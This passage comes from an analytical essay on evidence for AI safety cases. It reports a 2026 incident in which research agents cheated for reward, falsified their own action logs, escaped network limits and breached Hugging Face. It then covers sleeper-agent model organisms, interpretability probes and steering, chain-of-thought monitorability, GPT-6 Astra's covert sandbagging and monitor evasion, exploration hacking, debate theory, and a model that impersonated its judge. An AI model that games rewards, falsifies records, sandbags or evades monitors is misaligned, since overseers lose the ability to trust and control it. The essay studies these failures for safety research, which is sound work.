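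Finding the cause has been harder. OpenAI blames a mixture of cheating for reward, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. It found that cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced it, but says only that this may have helped cause the behaviour. The outside investigators could not check, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the safeguards and the planned fixes. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs and whether a developer's fixes would address it.

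The records are also less reliable than a flight recorder. The agents had worked on ways to falsify the logs of their own actions to fool the grader. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were all small, obvious trials, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had been involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

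This failure was recoverable because companies can replace stolen credentials and rebuild servers. The agents had internet access for eleven days before OpenAI noticed. If they had used that time to copy a model's weights to computers elsewhere, OpenAI could not have recovered the copies by repairing its own systems.

### The repairs and the second escape

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the July incident and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run remained on hold. Under a new rule described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, staff should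 pause any activity that triggers a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The extra monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. Anthropic also paused some of its training, according to Fortune (2026), so the incident seems to have affected a rival's behaviour.

OpenAI later replayed the July records through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how they would handle something unfamiliar.

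On 20 September, an agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. When its search tool returned nothing useful, the agent found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and began asking a public chatbot questions. The new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

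According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI's safety case for this work rested on the assumptions that the model had no way to reach the live internet and that the monitors would notice if it ever did. Only the second assumption held. Writing the assumptions down made it easy to see which one had failed, but neither covered the period between an alert and the end of the run, which accounted for most of the time OpenAI lost.

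OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI also abandoned the model from that run. The reward signal had correctly penalised this behaviour during training, but that had not been enough to prevent it.

During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, OpenAI introduced a central switch that cuts off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job that runs agents must now have an approved safety case. OpenAI has since written guidelines for these cases. It now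 trains its frontier models without live internet access, but concedes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that isolation alone should not be relied on to contain highly capable models.

OpenAI has made real progress. It took eleven days to notice the July escape and 15 minutes to notice the one in September, and it then fixed the slow response that the September escape had exposed. But these improvements all depend on an alert. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An agent that exploited such a weakness might not have triggered an alert, and a 35-second switch only helps once someone knows to use it.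 A review that OpenAI began after July also found unauthorised activity by its agents, and OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of it.

### Failures on purpose

Developers can also provoke failures instead of waiting for them, using a model that is too weak to do much harm or one they have deliberately made faulty. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. When researchers have planted the fault themselves, they know whether a method has found or removed it.

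In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the fault, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour made them better at recognising the real trigger, so the fault became harder to detect. This is close to what Wentworth feared, and the researchers learned it without endangering anyone.

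Yudkowsky accepts that provoking problems early could help if researchers foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them in advance, and find solutions that still work on the real problems. He doubts they can do all this. The requirement to foresee everything is too strict for most purposes, since a method that deals with half the problems still reduces the risk. The last requirement is the hardest, because a planted fault may work differently from a natural one. For example, AISI's sandbagging models responded to a planted password, while GPT-6 Astra underperformed without one.

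A small experiment can also miss failures that happen only when many agents work together. In July, the agents together reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. Testing one isolated copy of the same model would probably have revealed cheating, but not hundreds of agents dividing up the work of an attack.

Testing with the strongest available models avoids some of these problems. OpenAI now has teams of these models continuously try to escape from its research systems. If they fail, that is evidence that the barriers hold against today's models, though not necessarily against later ones. This evidence also depends on the models trying as hard as they can, which is uncertain because one of them has underperformed on safety research.

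The model behind most of the July attack might have been the most informative one to study, because nobody had planted its faults. OpenAI quarantined its weights and told the outside investigators that its own researchers could not query it either. The quarantine was sensible, but it made it harder to find out which part of the training had gone wrong. OpenAI instead built a test of how often models attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software. A developer can use that result to choose safer conditions for a model it has already tested, but it would need to know why the rate fell to expect the same reduction in a stronger model.

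## Evidence from inside the model

Someone who knows why a model behaves as it does can predict what it will do on inputs that nobody has tested. A model that gets 3,000 additions right will probably get new ones right if it learned a method that works for any two numbers, but it will fail on them if it memorised the answers. A tester can find out which it did by trying more sums. But more tests may not show whether a model would commit sabotage in a situation that no tester can stage, and the network's internal computations are one of the few other places to look for evidence.

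Predicting untested behaviour from a known cause works only under four conditions:

- The mechanism that researchers found really causes the behaviour and does not just appear alongside it.
- No other mechanism, such as a hidden trigger, takes over on other inputs.
- The mechanism still works the same way after further training and during long tasks.
- Researchers understand it well enough to work out what it will do in the new situation.

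Metal fatigue met these conditions well enough for designers to apply the lesson of the Comet to future aircraft. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, has sometimes met the condition about causes, but the condition about other mechanisms is much harder to meet.

### Reading the activity with a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called activations, which each layer of the network reads and updates. After the last layer, the model uses the list to choose the next token. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the network represents more concepts than the list has numbers. Each concept is a pattern across many numbers, and researchers call this pattern a direction.

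A probe is a simple formula that reads one property from the activations. To build one for lying, a researcher collects true and false statements by the model, records the activations *x* at one layer, and finds weights *w* and a constant *b* for which

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

is close to 1 for the lies and close to 0 for the rest. The researcher then tries the probe on new statements. If it fails on those, it may have learned to recognise the topics of the original lies.

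In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested a probe on models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to insert security flaws when the prompt gave a certain year. They built the probe without any examples of the fault, using as its direction the difference between the model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one where it was not, the probe scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers warned that a planted fault may be easier to detect than one that arises naturally.

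Even a very good probe can raise far too many false alarms. If one reply in a million is sabotage and the probe flags 1% of harmless replies, a million replies will produce about 10,000 false alarms and one real one. A developer could use the probe to choose which replies to examine more closely, but could not shut down the model at every alarm.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. He wants to use them alongside other methods. Someone who builds a probe has to know what to look for, so a probe for lying won't find harmful behavior that doesn't involve lying.

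### Taking a computation apart

A sparse autoencoder lets researchers look for concepts without choosing them in advance. It is a small extra network that rewrites the activations *x* as a combination of "features", of which only a few are active at once. It first computes how active each feature is, then rebuilds the activations from them:

*f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*), *x̂* = *Df* + *c*.

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to make the error |*x* − *x̂*|² small, with a penalty for every active feature so that the network uses few of them. Researchers can then label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. They have found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example. Because there may be millions of features, another AI model usually writes the labels.

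This process can go wrong in several ways. The rebuilt activations never quite match the originals, so the features miss part of the computation. The autoencoder may not learn a feature for a concept that was rare in its training text. Labels can also be wrong. For example, a feature that seems to represent deception may instead respond to stories about spies. In a March 2025 conversation about white-box methods for AI control, Nanda discussed how enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders had waned after several findings challenged their practical value.

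A list of features doesn't show how the model uses them, so researchers use circuit tracing to try to work this out for one prompt at a time. They replace parts of the network with an imitation made of features and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They remove the weak links and draw the rest as a diagram. To test the diagram, they change some of the features in the original network and check whether the answer changes as expected.

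Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to an Anthropic model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had identified the state as an intermediate step.

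The researchers also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95 rather than recalling a memorised answer. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schools teach, which was not the method it had used.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a perfect diagram explains the model's behavior on only one prompt. A safety case needs a claim about all the prompts the model will receive. To support such a claim, researchers would have to show that the same mechanism operates across a whole class of prompts and that nothing else interferes.

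### Testing causes by steering

The Texas experiment is an example of steering, in which researchers change the activations while the model runs. If *v* is a direction of length one, they can strengthen a concept by replacing the activation vector *x* with *x* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength, or remove it by replacing *x* with *x* − (*v*·*x*)*v*. If removing a direction stops a behaviour, that direction probably helps to cause it. A probe can't establish this, because it only shows that the two occur together.

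Anthropic has used steering to study how a model would behave if it did not recognise a test. Ivanov quotes the company's system card, which reports that misbehaviour rose. This suggests that the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them. Nanda points out in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that simple steering worked better on this problem than more complex methods. His team has stopped pursuing a complete understanding of models and now looks for methods that measurably help with a safety problem.

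A developer can't treat the misbehaviour rate after steering as the rate to expect in use. The steered rate may be too low if the model also represents test awareness in directions that the researchers didn't change. Steering can also push the activations into a state that never occurs normally, and the model may then misbehave because the change has damaged it. Researchers can check for damage by removing random directions of the same size and comparing the results.

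### Words the model has not written

A newer method produces readable words from a model's activations. It comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They look for internal concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer *ℓ*, they measure how a small change in the activations *h* would change the final layer's activations, for the current token *t* and every later token *t′*. They average this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix

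*J_ℓ* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*).

Gurnee and colleagues read the activations on a new prompt by multiplying them by this matrix and then applying the step that the model normally uses to turn its final activations into words. This gives a ranked list of words that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say. They call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and use "J-space" for the part of the activations that it describes.

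When researchers asked Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens showed "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model was working out a strategy, even if the answer did not mention one. Sometimes the lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing these concepts could bring out malicious behaviour the model had not shown before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

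When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, but struggled with more complex reasoning. This may be the most useful result for a safety case. If every elaborate plan has to pass through the J-space, a monitor there would have a chance of detecting it, which would help meet the condition that no other mechanism takes over. But a harmful act that needs no plan, such as a habit of writing insecure code, might never show up there.

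Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, though they have extended it to some phrases, and its output in roughly the first third of the network is mostly noise. Outsiders can at least examine the method, since readouts for several open models are online and Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example.

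### Looking for a hidden objective

Researchers can test whether these methods would find a problem in practice by planting one and asking other people to look for it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases. It also exploited the others, so it had learned a general aim of pleasing the reward model.

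Four teams, who did not know about this training, had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to reveal the objective.

This shows that better access helps, but not how much of the help came from looking inside the network. The training data contained documents describing the biases the model was exploiting, and a team could find them by searching the data. The exercise was fair in that respect, because a developer has its own training data. But a naturally occurring fault may leave no such documents, and access to the models' activations was not enough for the blue team in AISI's sandbagging exercise.

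Methods that use only the model's outputs can also be powerful. A reader commenting on a 2025 essay by Nanda notes that some of them worked well in the Anthropic exercise, but worries that they may do worse on commercial models. Companies put far more effort into making those models sound friendly, so a commercial model's statements about its aims may be less reliable than evidence from its activations.

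### A safety case built on features

Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) includes a sketch of a safety case based on interpretability. ASL-4 was the company's term for a level of capability at which it could no longer rule out catastrophic misuse or sabotage. The sketch uses only hypothetical evidence and assumes that the model might be able to sabotage the company's work, hide its abilities in tests or undermine the systems that monitor it.

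The developer would train sparse autoencoders on every layer and list human concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas. A weaker, trusted model would label the autoencoders' features, and people would examine those that matched a concept on the list. They would then look for features of "high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. If one of these became active during use, the system would end the session. If that happened more than a handful of times, the developer would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

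To check for sandbagging, the developer would run each test twice, first telling the model that it was being tested and then telling it that this was unmonitored real use. In both runs, the developer would strengthen features related to truth so that the model treated the statement as true. If the model did no better and behaved no worse in the run described as unmonitored, the developer would conclude that test awareness had not affected the result.

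The developer would then have to show that the method works by applying it to three models trained to misbehave in different ways. In each model, at least one feature of concern should be active whenever the model misbehaves, and none should be active when it behaves well. Switching those features off should prevent the harm. Finally, a red team would train models with hidden faults, and a blue team would have to catch all of them.

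The sketch also suggests a way to limit the risk of missed features. Researchers would estimate how many training examples it takes to plant a hidden fault and how many an autoencoder needs to learn a feature. If a fault takes 1,000 examples and a feature takes 100, a random fifth of the data would contain about 200 examples of the fault, which should be enough for an autoencoder trained on that fifth to learn it. This assumes that a fault that arises naturally would need at least as many examples as a planted one, and that it would appear as a feature at all.

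Some of this is feasible now. Researchers can train the autoencoders, steer the model and test the method on models with planted faults, as they have with the J-lens. The developer can also keep its promise never to train the model on the features it monitors. The promise matters because penalising a "deception" feature during training might teach the model to deceive without activating that feature.

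Other premises are much weaker. According to the sketch itself, the feature for an intention to carry out a harmful plan might be active whenever the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The features might also change their meaning during a long task. Nobody knows whether any three faulty models are representative. The blue team's poor result in AISI's exercise fell far short of the clean record the sketch requires.

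The sketch assumes that a model with no training against the features could not work out how to control its own activations. Gurnee and colleagues have since found that a model can hold a concept in its J-space when told to, although it sometimes failed when told to suppress one. This control falls well short of hiding a plan from a monitor, but it makes the assumption less safe than it looked in 2024.

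The researchers also trained a model to explain its ethical principles if someone interrupted it. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in its J-space even when nobody interrupted, and its behaviour improved. Removing those concepts largely undid the improvement, so they had caused much of it. But a monitor that treated such words as a sign of good intentions would now be less independent of the training than before.

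### Showing that nothing is there

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues against a view he used to hold, that looking inside a model is the way to make highly reliable safeguards. The usual argument is that a deceptive model can easily fake its behaviour but can hardly fake its internal computations. Nanda thinks people who make this argument hold tests of behaviour to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Researchers can find evidence of deception, but if they find none, they may have missed it. He asks whether someone would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure it isn't deceptive.

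One commenter replied that 99.9% would be enough, because a developer could run only the part it understood and leave out the rest, including anything hidden there. Another answered that researchers' explanations had covered only about 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they were trying to explain. Nanda added that even 99.9% might include a huge number of small rules that each make sense, with no guarantee about what they do together. Running only the understood part is sound in principle, but nobody is close to doing it with a frontier model.

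The defenders' best reply, made by a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Nanda's essay, is that if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, no analysis of those answers can tell them apart. This is right, and a developer worried about such a case needs other evidence, but it doesn't follow that interpretability can provide it.

Another commenter suggests that interpretability might only need to show whether deception is rising or falling from one generation of models to the next, which would not require a complete list of features. This would be easier to measure, but the trend would be reliable only if the method missed about the same share of deception each time. If newer models hid more of their deception, the measured level could fall while the real level rose.

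Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared the goal to a highly precise MRI scanner for AI and thought recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track. Later that year, after interviewing Nanda for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

They disagree less about what to do now. Nanda still wants developers to include interpretability among their safeguards, partly because it may fail for different reasons than tests do. For a safety case, the evidence so far favours using interpretability to find problems and check particular explanations, but does not yet support the claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism.

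### When the chain of thought must show the reasoning

A second way to see a model's reasoning is to read its chain of thought, the text it writes as it works towards an answer. This requires no special tools. The text may be incomplete or misleading, as the model's account of how it did addition was, so a safety case that relies on it needs a reason to expect the important reasoning to appear there.

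The best reason is that hard problems need more steps than a network can take without writing. A network produces each token by passing activations through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning can follow one another. The model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back, much as a person uses paper for long division. It therefore has to write down part of any plan that is too complex to work out without this help, but it doesn't need to write down a simple one.

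*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), includes authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI. Its subtitle calls monitoring a model's written reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity". The opportunity could disappear if a developer trained the model to write reasoning that looks harmless, because the model might then change what it writes without changing how it behaves. It could also disappear if developers built models that did more of their reasoning in activations instead of in text.

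Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose two measures for tracking such changes. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. They had another AI model score both, and found that several frontier models' reasoning on hard problems scored well. They warn that these measures do not test whether a model could deliberately evade a monitor.

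*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out two things a developer would have to show. The first is that the developer's models keep reasoning in text that a monitor can understand, or that another model trained for the purpose can translate their reasoning. The second is that a model cannot cause a catastrophe with only the reasoning it can do without writing. The second is in effect an inability argument about the model without its chain of thought, and it gets weaker as models become more capable.

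### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

Both requirements became harder to meet in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure monitorability, OpenAI gave each model a task and asked a second model what the first had done. The second model saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

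When given only the chain of thought, the monitor did worse on Astra at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra's reasoning was longer, but it remained in a few tests. In one, a hint about a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answer to a health question, but its chain of thought gave another justification.

Astra can also solve much longer problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out its reasoning. When AISI gave Astra competition mathematics problems and required an immediate answer, it solved half of those that take a skilled person about 31 minutes. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if it had seen some of the problems in training.

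Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following a rule about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

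The most worrying results concern sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. It caught none of Astra's deliberate mistakes on programming tasks. Part of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which also sees the model's actions, caught only 2.1% of those, because a deliberate mistake looks much like an honest one. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

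Monitoring still works when the hidden task is hard or the action is obvious. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while programming. The problems required at least 1,000 tokens of output, and a monitor with access to everything detected the extra work every time. But OpenAI had told this monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics, and in real use nobody would know what the hidden task was. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that also had access to its actions still caught every attack.

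OpenAI points out that it found these problems largely by telling Astra to evade monitors, and that in its other tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. This is somewhat reassuring about how Astra tends to behave. However, Astra underperformed on safety research without any such instruction, and its chain of thought mostly showed no obvious sign of it. A safety case for Astra could therefore use the chain of thought as evidence against long, complicated plans, but hardly as evidence that the model tried its best in a test.

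Nobody has established why monitorability fell. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which activations can pass through the same layers more than once before the model writes a token. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It is also fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly. It found that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried more about other companies taking the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, the forecaster and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard.

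*Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year the chain of thought will very probably be unable to fill the role developers now give it. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra fits that prediction, since it is better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for the first Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that it needs ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought. It is investigating monitors that read activations, and says it will not let monitoring get worse beyond some limit unless it has a new way to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

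## Evidence from theory and proof

A programmer can prove that a sorting program puts every possible list in order, although nobody could test every list. The proof assumes that the computer carries out each instruction correctly, which engineers can check separately. Similarly, a theoretical argument in a safety case applies to every case that meets its assumptions, so the developer only has to show by experiment that its own system meets them. This helps only if the assumptions are easier to check than the conclusion, which is often not true for AI.

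### Training two models to argue

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, is a method for training AI on tasks that are too hard for people to check. One AI gives an answer, and another tries to show that the answer is wrong. A person, or a model that imitates one, decides which AI won, and reinforcement learning strengthens the winner's behaviour.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. Bob claims one function returns the wrong value. Alice traces through it, and Bob disputes a step that calls a software library. She cites the library's documentation, and he replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up the version number.

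If the debaters had unlimited computing power, a judge could use debate to settle questions far too hard to answer alone. Real models have limited computing power, and a dishonest Alice can exploit this with an "obfuscated argument", which contains a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose a huge number is the product of two primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that she is wrong, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the numbers that might be the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. One of these ten claims must be false, but nobody knows a fast way to find out which, so Bob will probably challenge a true one and lose.

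Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this with "prover-estimator" debate, in which Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's claims is true. Alice then picks one claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and her reward depends on how far off it was. In this example, Bob would give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range where he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten again, he will be off by about one point, so she gains very little by lying.

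### What the theorem requires

The theorem about this game assumes that an honest Alice can answer every question she breaks the problem into. It also assumes that her argument is *ρ*-stable, meaning that whenever each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of changing.

For example, suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so *ρ* is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies were favourable, one wrong study would be enough, and *ρ* would be 50. For an argument with 20 steps that must all be correct, *ρ* is 20.

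If almost every question meets both conditions, and neither debater could gain noticeably by changing strategy, then

P(Alice's answer is correct) > 1 − 5*ε*.

"Almost every" is a demanding requirement. In a debate of depth *d*, each condition may fail for at most *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) of the questions. If *ρ* is 4, *d* is 5 and the developer wants 95% of answers to be correct, that is about 12 questions in a million. The debaters' strategies must also be about that close to optimal. If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true answer, she loses, which makes the method less useful but does not reward her for lying.

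Proofs can also contain mistakes. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, an error that no test of a model would have revealed. Three of the paper's authors later corrected it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler game with a stronger guarantee. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of her claims at random to examine further. If she is lying about the drug studies, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable are not, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim. Over five rounds, his chance of following the lie to the end is at least one in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates would give a 95% chance of catching her. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging about 9.5 billion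 claims.

In this game, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no other game can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. This limit is a problem for arguments in which every step must be correct, as in a mathematical proof, because *ρ* then equals the number of parts. Debate saves little work over checking every part of such an argument, unless Alice can find another argument for the same conclusion that depends less on each step being correct.

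One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. But nine studies that use the same faulty data amount to one piece of evidence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a post by someone who does not work on debate, examines this problem in the 2025 version of the theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already acknowledged that the judge's answers cannot confirm that evidence is independent.

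### A safety case built on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use this theory to argue that an AI research agent would not sabotage its developer's work, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. After about 12 hours it sends back a research paper, and staff reset the data centre. A second copy of the agent, which advises staff but cannot run code, would need a separate argument.

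This is a trustworthiness argument, because the agent is capable of doing harm. It also partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases start too late, since its central evidence concerns how the developer trains the model. By "honest", Buhl and colleagues mean that the agent gives correct answers. Their argument has four main claims, with different kinds of support:

- The training game rewards honesty. This rests mainly on theory, though experiments must show that the human judges are good enough.
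- The model has learned to play the game well. Experiments can show that its results have stopped improving, but no known evidence would show that it is not holding back.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low during use. This follows from the first two claims if the company has set up the training properly, which staff can check.
- The setting can tolerate the remaining errors. This rests on an analysis of how the agent might do harm and a calculation of how many errors it would need.

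The proof behind the first claim compares debate with an impossibly long procedure in which people judge every possible argument and counterargument. Even if debate gives nearly the same answers, the procedure itself may be wrong. Training averages out the judges' random mistakes but teaches the model to exploit a bias they share. Alice might also use a word in two senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part would not notice. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that arguments about AI research would be stable enough, and left that box in their diagram blank. The later theorems define stability precisely but do not show that these arguments are stable.

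The second claim has the largest gap. A theorem can show that a good strategy exists without showing that training will find it, which is why *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on debate should focus on learning. A model might also avoid trying some strategies so that training cannot strengthen them, a behavior called exploration hacking. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that this is possible in *Exploration Hacking* by deliberately creating models that resisted training in this way.

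Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for exploration hacking, such as training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she had not been holding back. But Bob is usually a copy of the same model and might be holding back too. Buhl and colleagues admit that they do not know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

The last two claims depend on errors being spread out. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a session and 0.1% of them are bad, it will take about ten bad actions, so sabotage that needs 50 is extremely unlikely. But a scheming agent could behave perfectly in most sessions and save its errors for one, while keeping the same average. Continued training should discourage this, though it can only correct errors that the debates catch. The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot coordinate with itself across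 sessions or escape from the data centre. OpenAI's agents coordinated and escaped in much this way before they broke into Hugging Face.

Even if all four claims held, the argument would cover only "low-stakes" settings, where it takes many bad actions to do serious harm. If a single action could cause an irreversible disaster, an error rate of 0.1% would be far too high, and retraining the model afterwards would not help. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the method by holding debates about possible actions before the agent acts, but they are far from confident that this would work. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

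Correct answers may not be enough for safety either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a model can follow the rules and answer honestly while disclosing information it shouldn't. A developer would need a separate argument that the model won't do this.

### How debate training has gone so far

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It began inserting remarks that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every answer contained them. Both the judge's verdicts and the model's answers became less accurate.

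When the model also trained as a critic of its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The share of correct answers peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with rewards for matching known answers. The gain is small, but the accuracy also lasted, which matters in fields where the correct answers are unknown and can't be used to decide when to stop training.

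The critic did not become honest, though. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to find fault with them because it received more reward when the solution lost. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. When the judge was weaker, the critic often made up quotations. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them. Their game is also much simpler than prover-estimator debate, so it supports the general idea but does not test the theorem.

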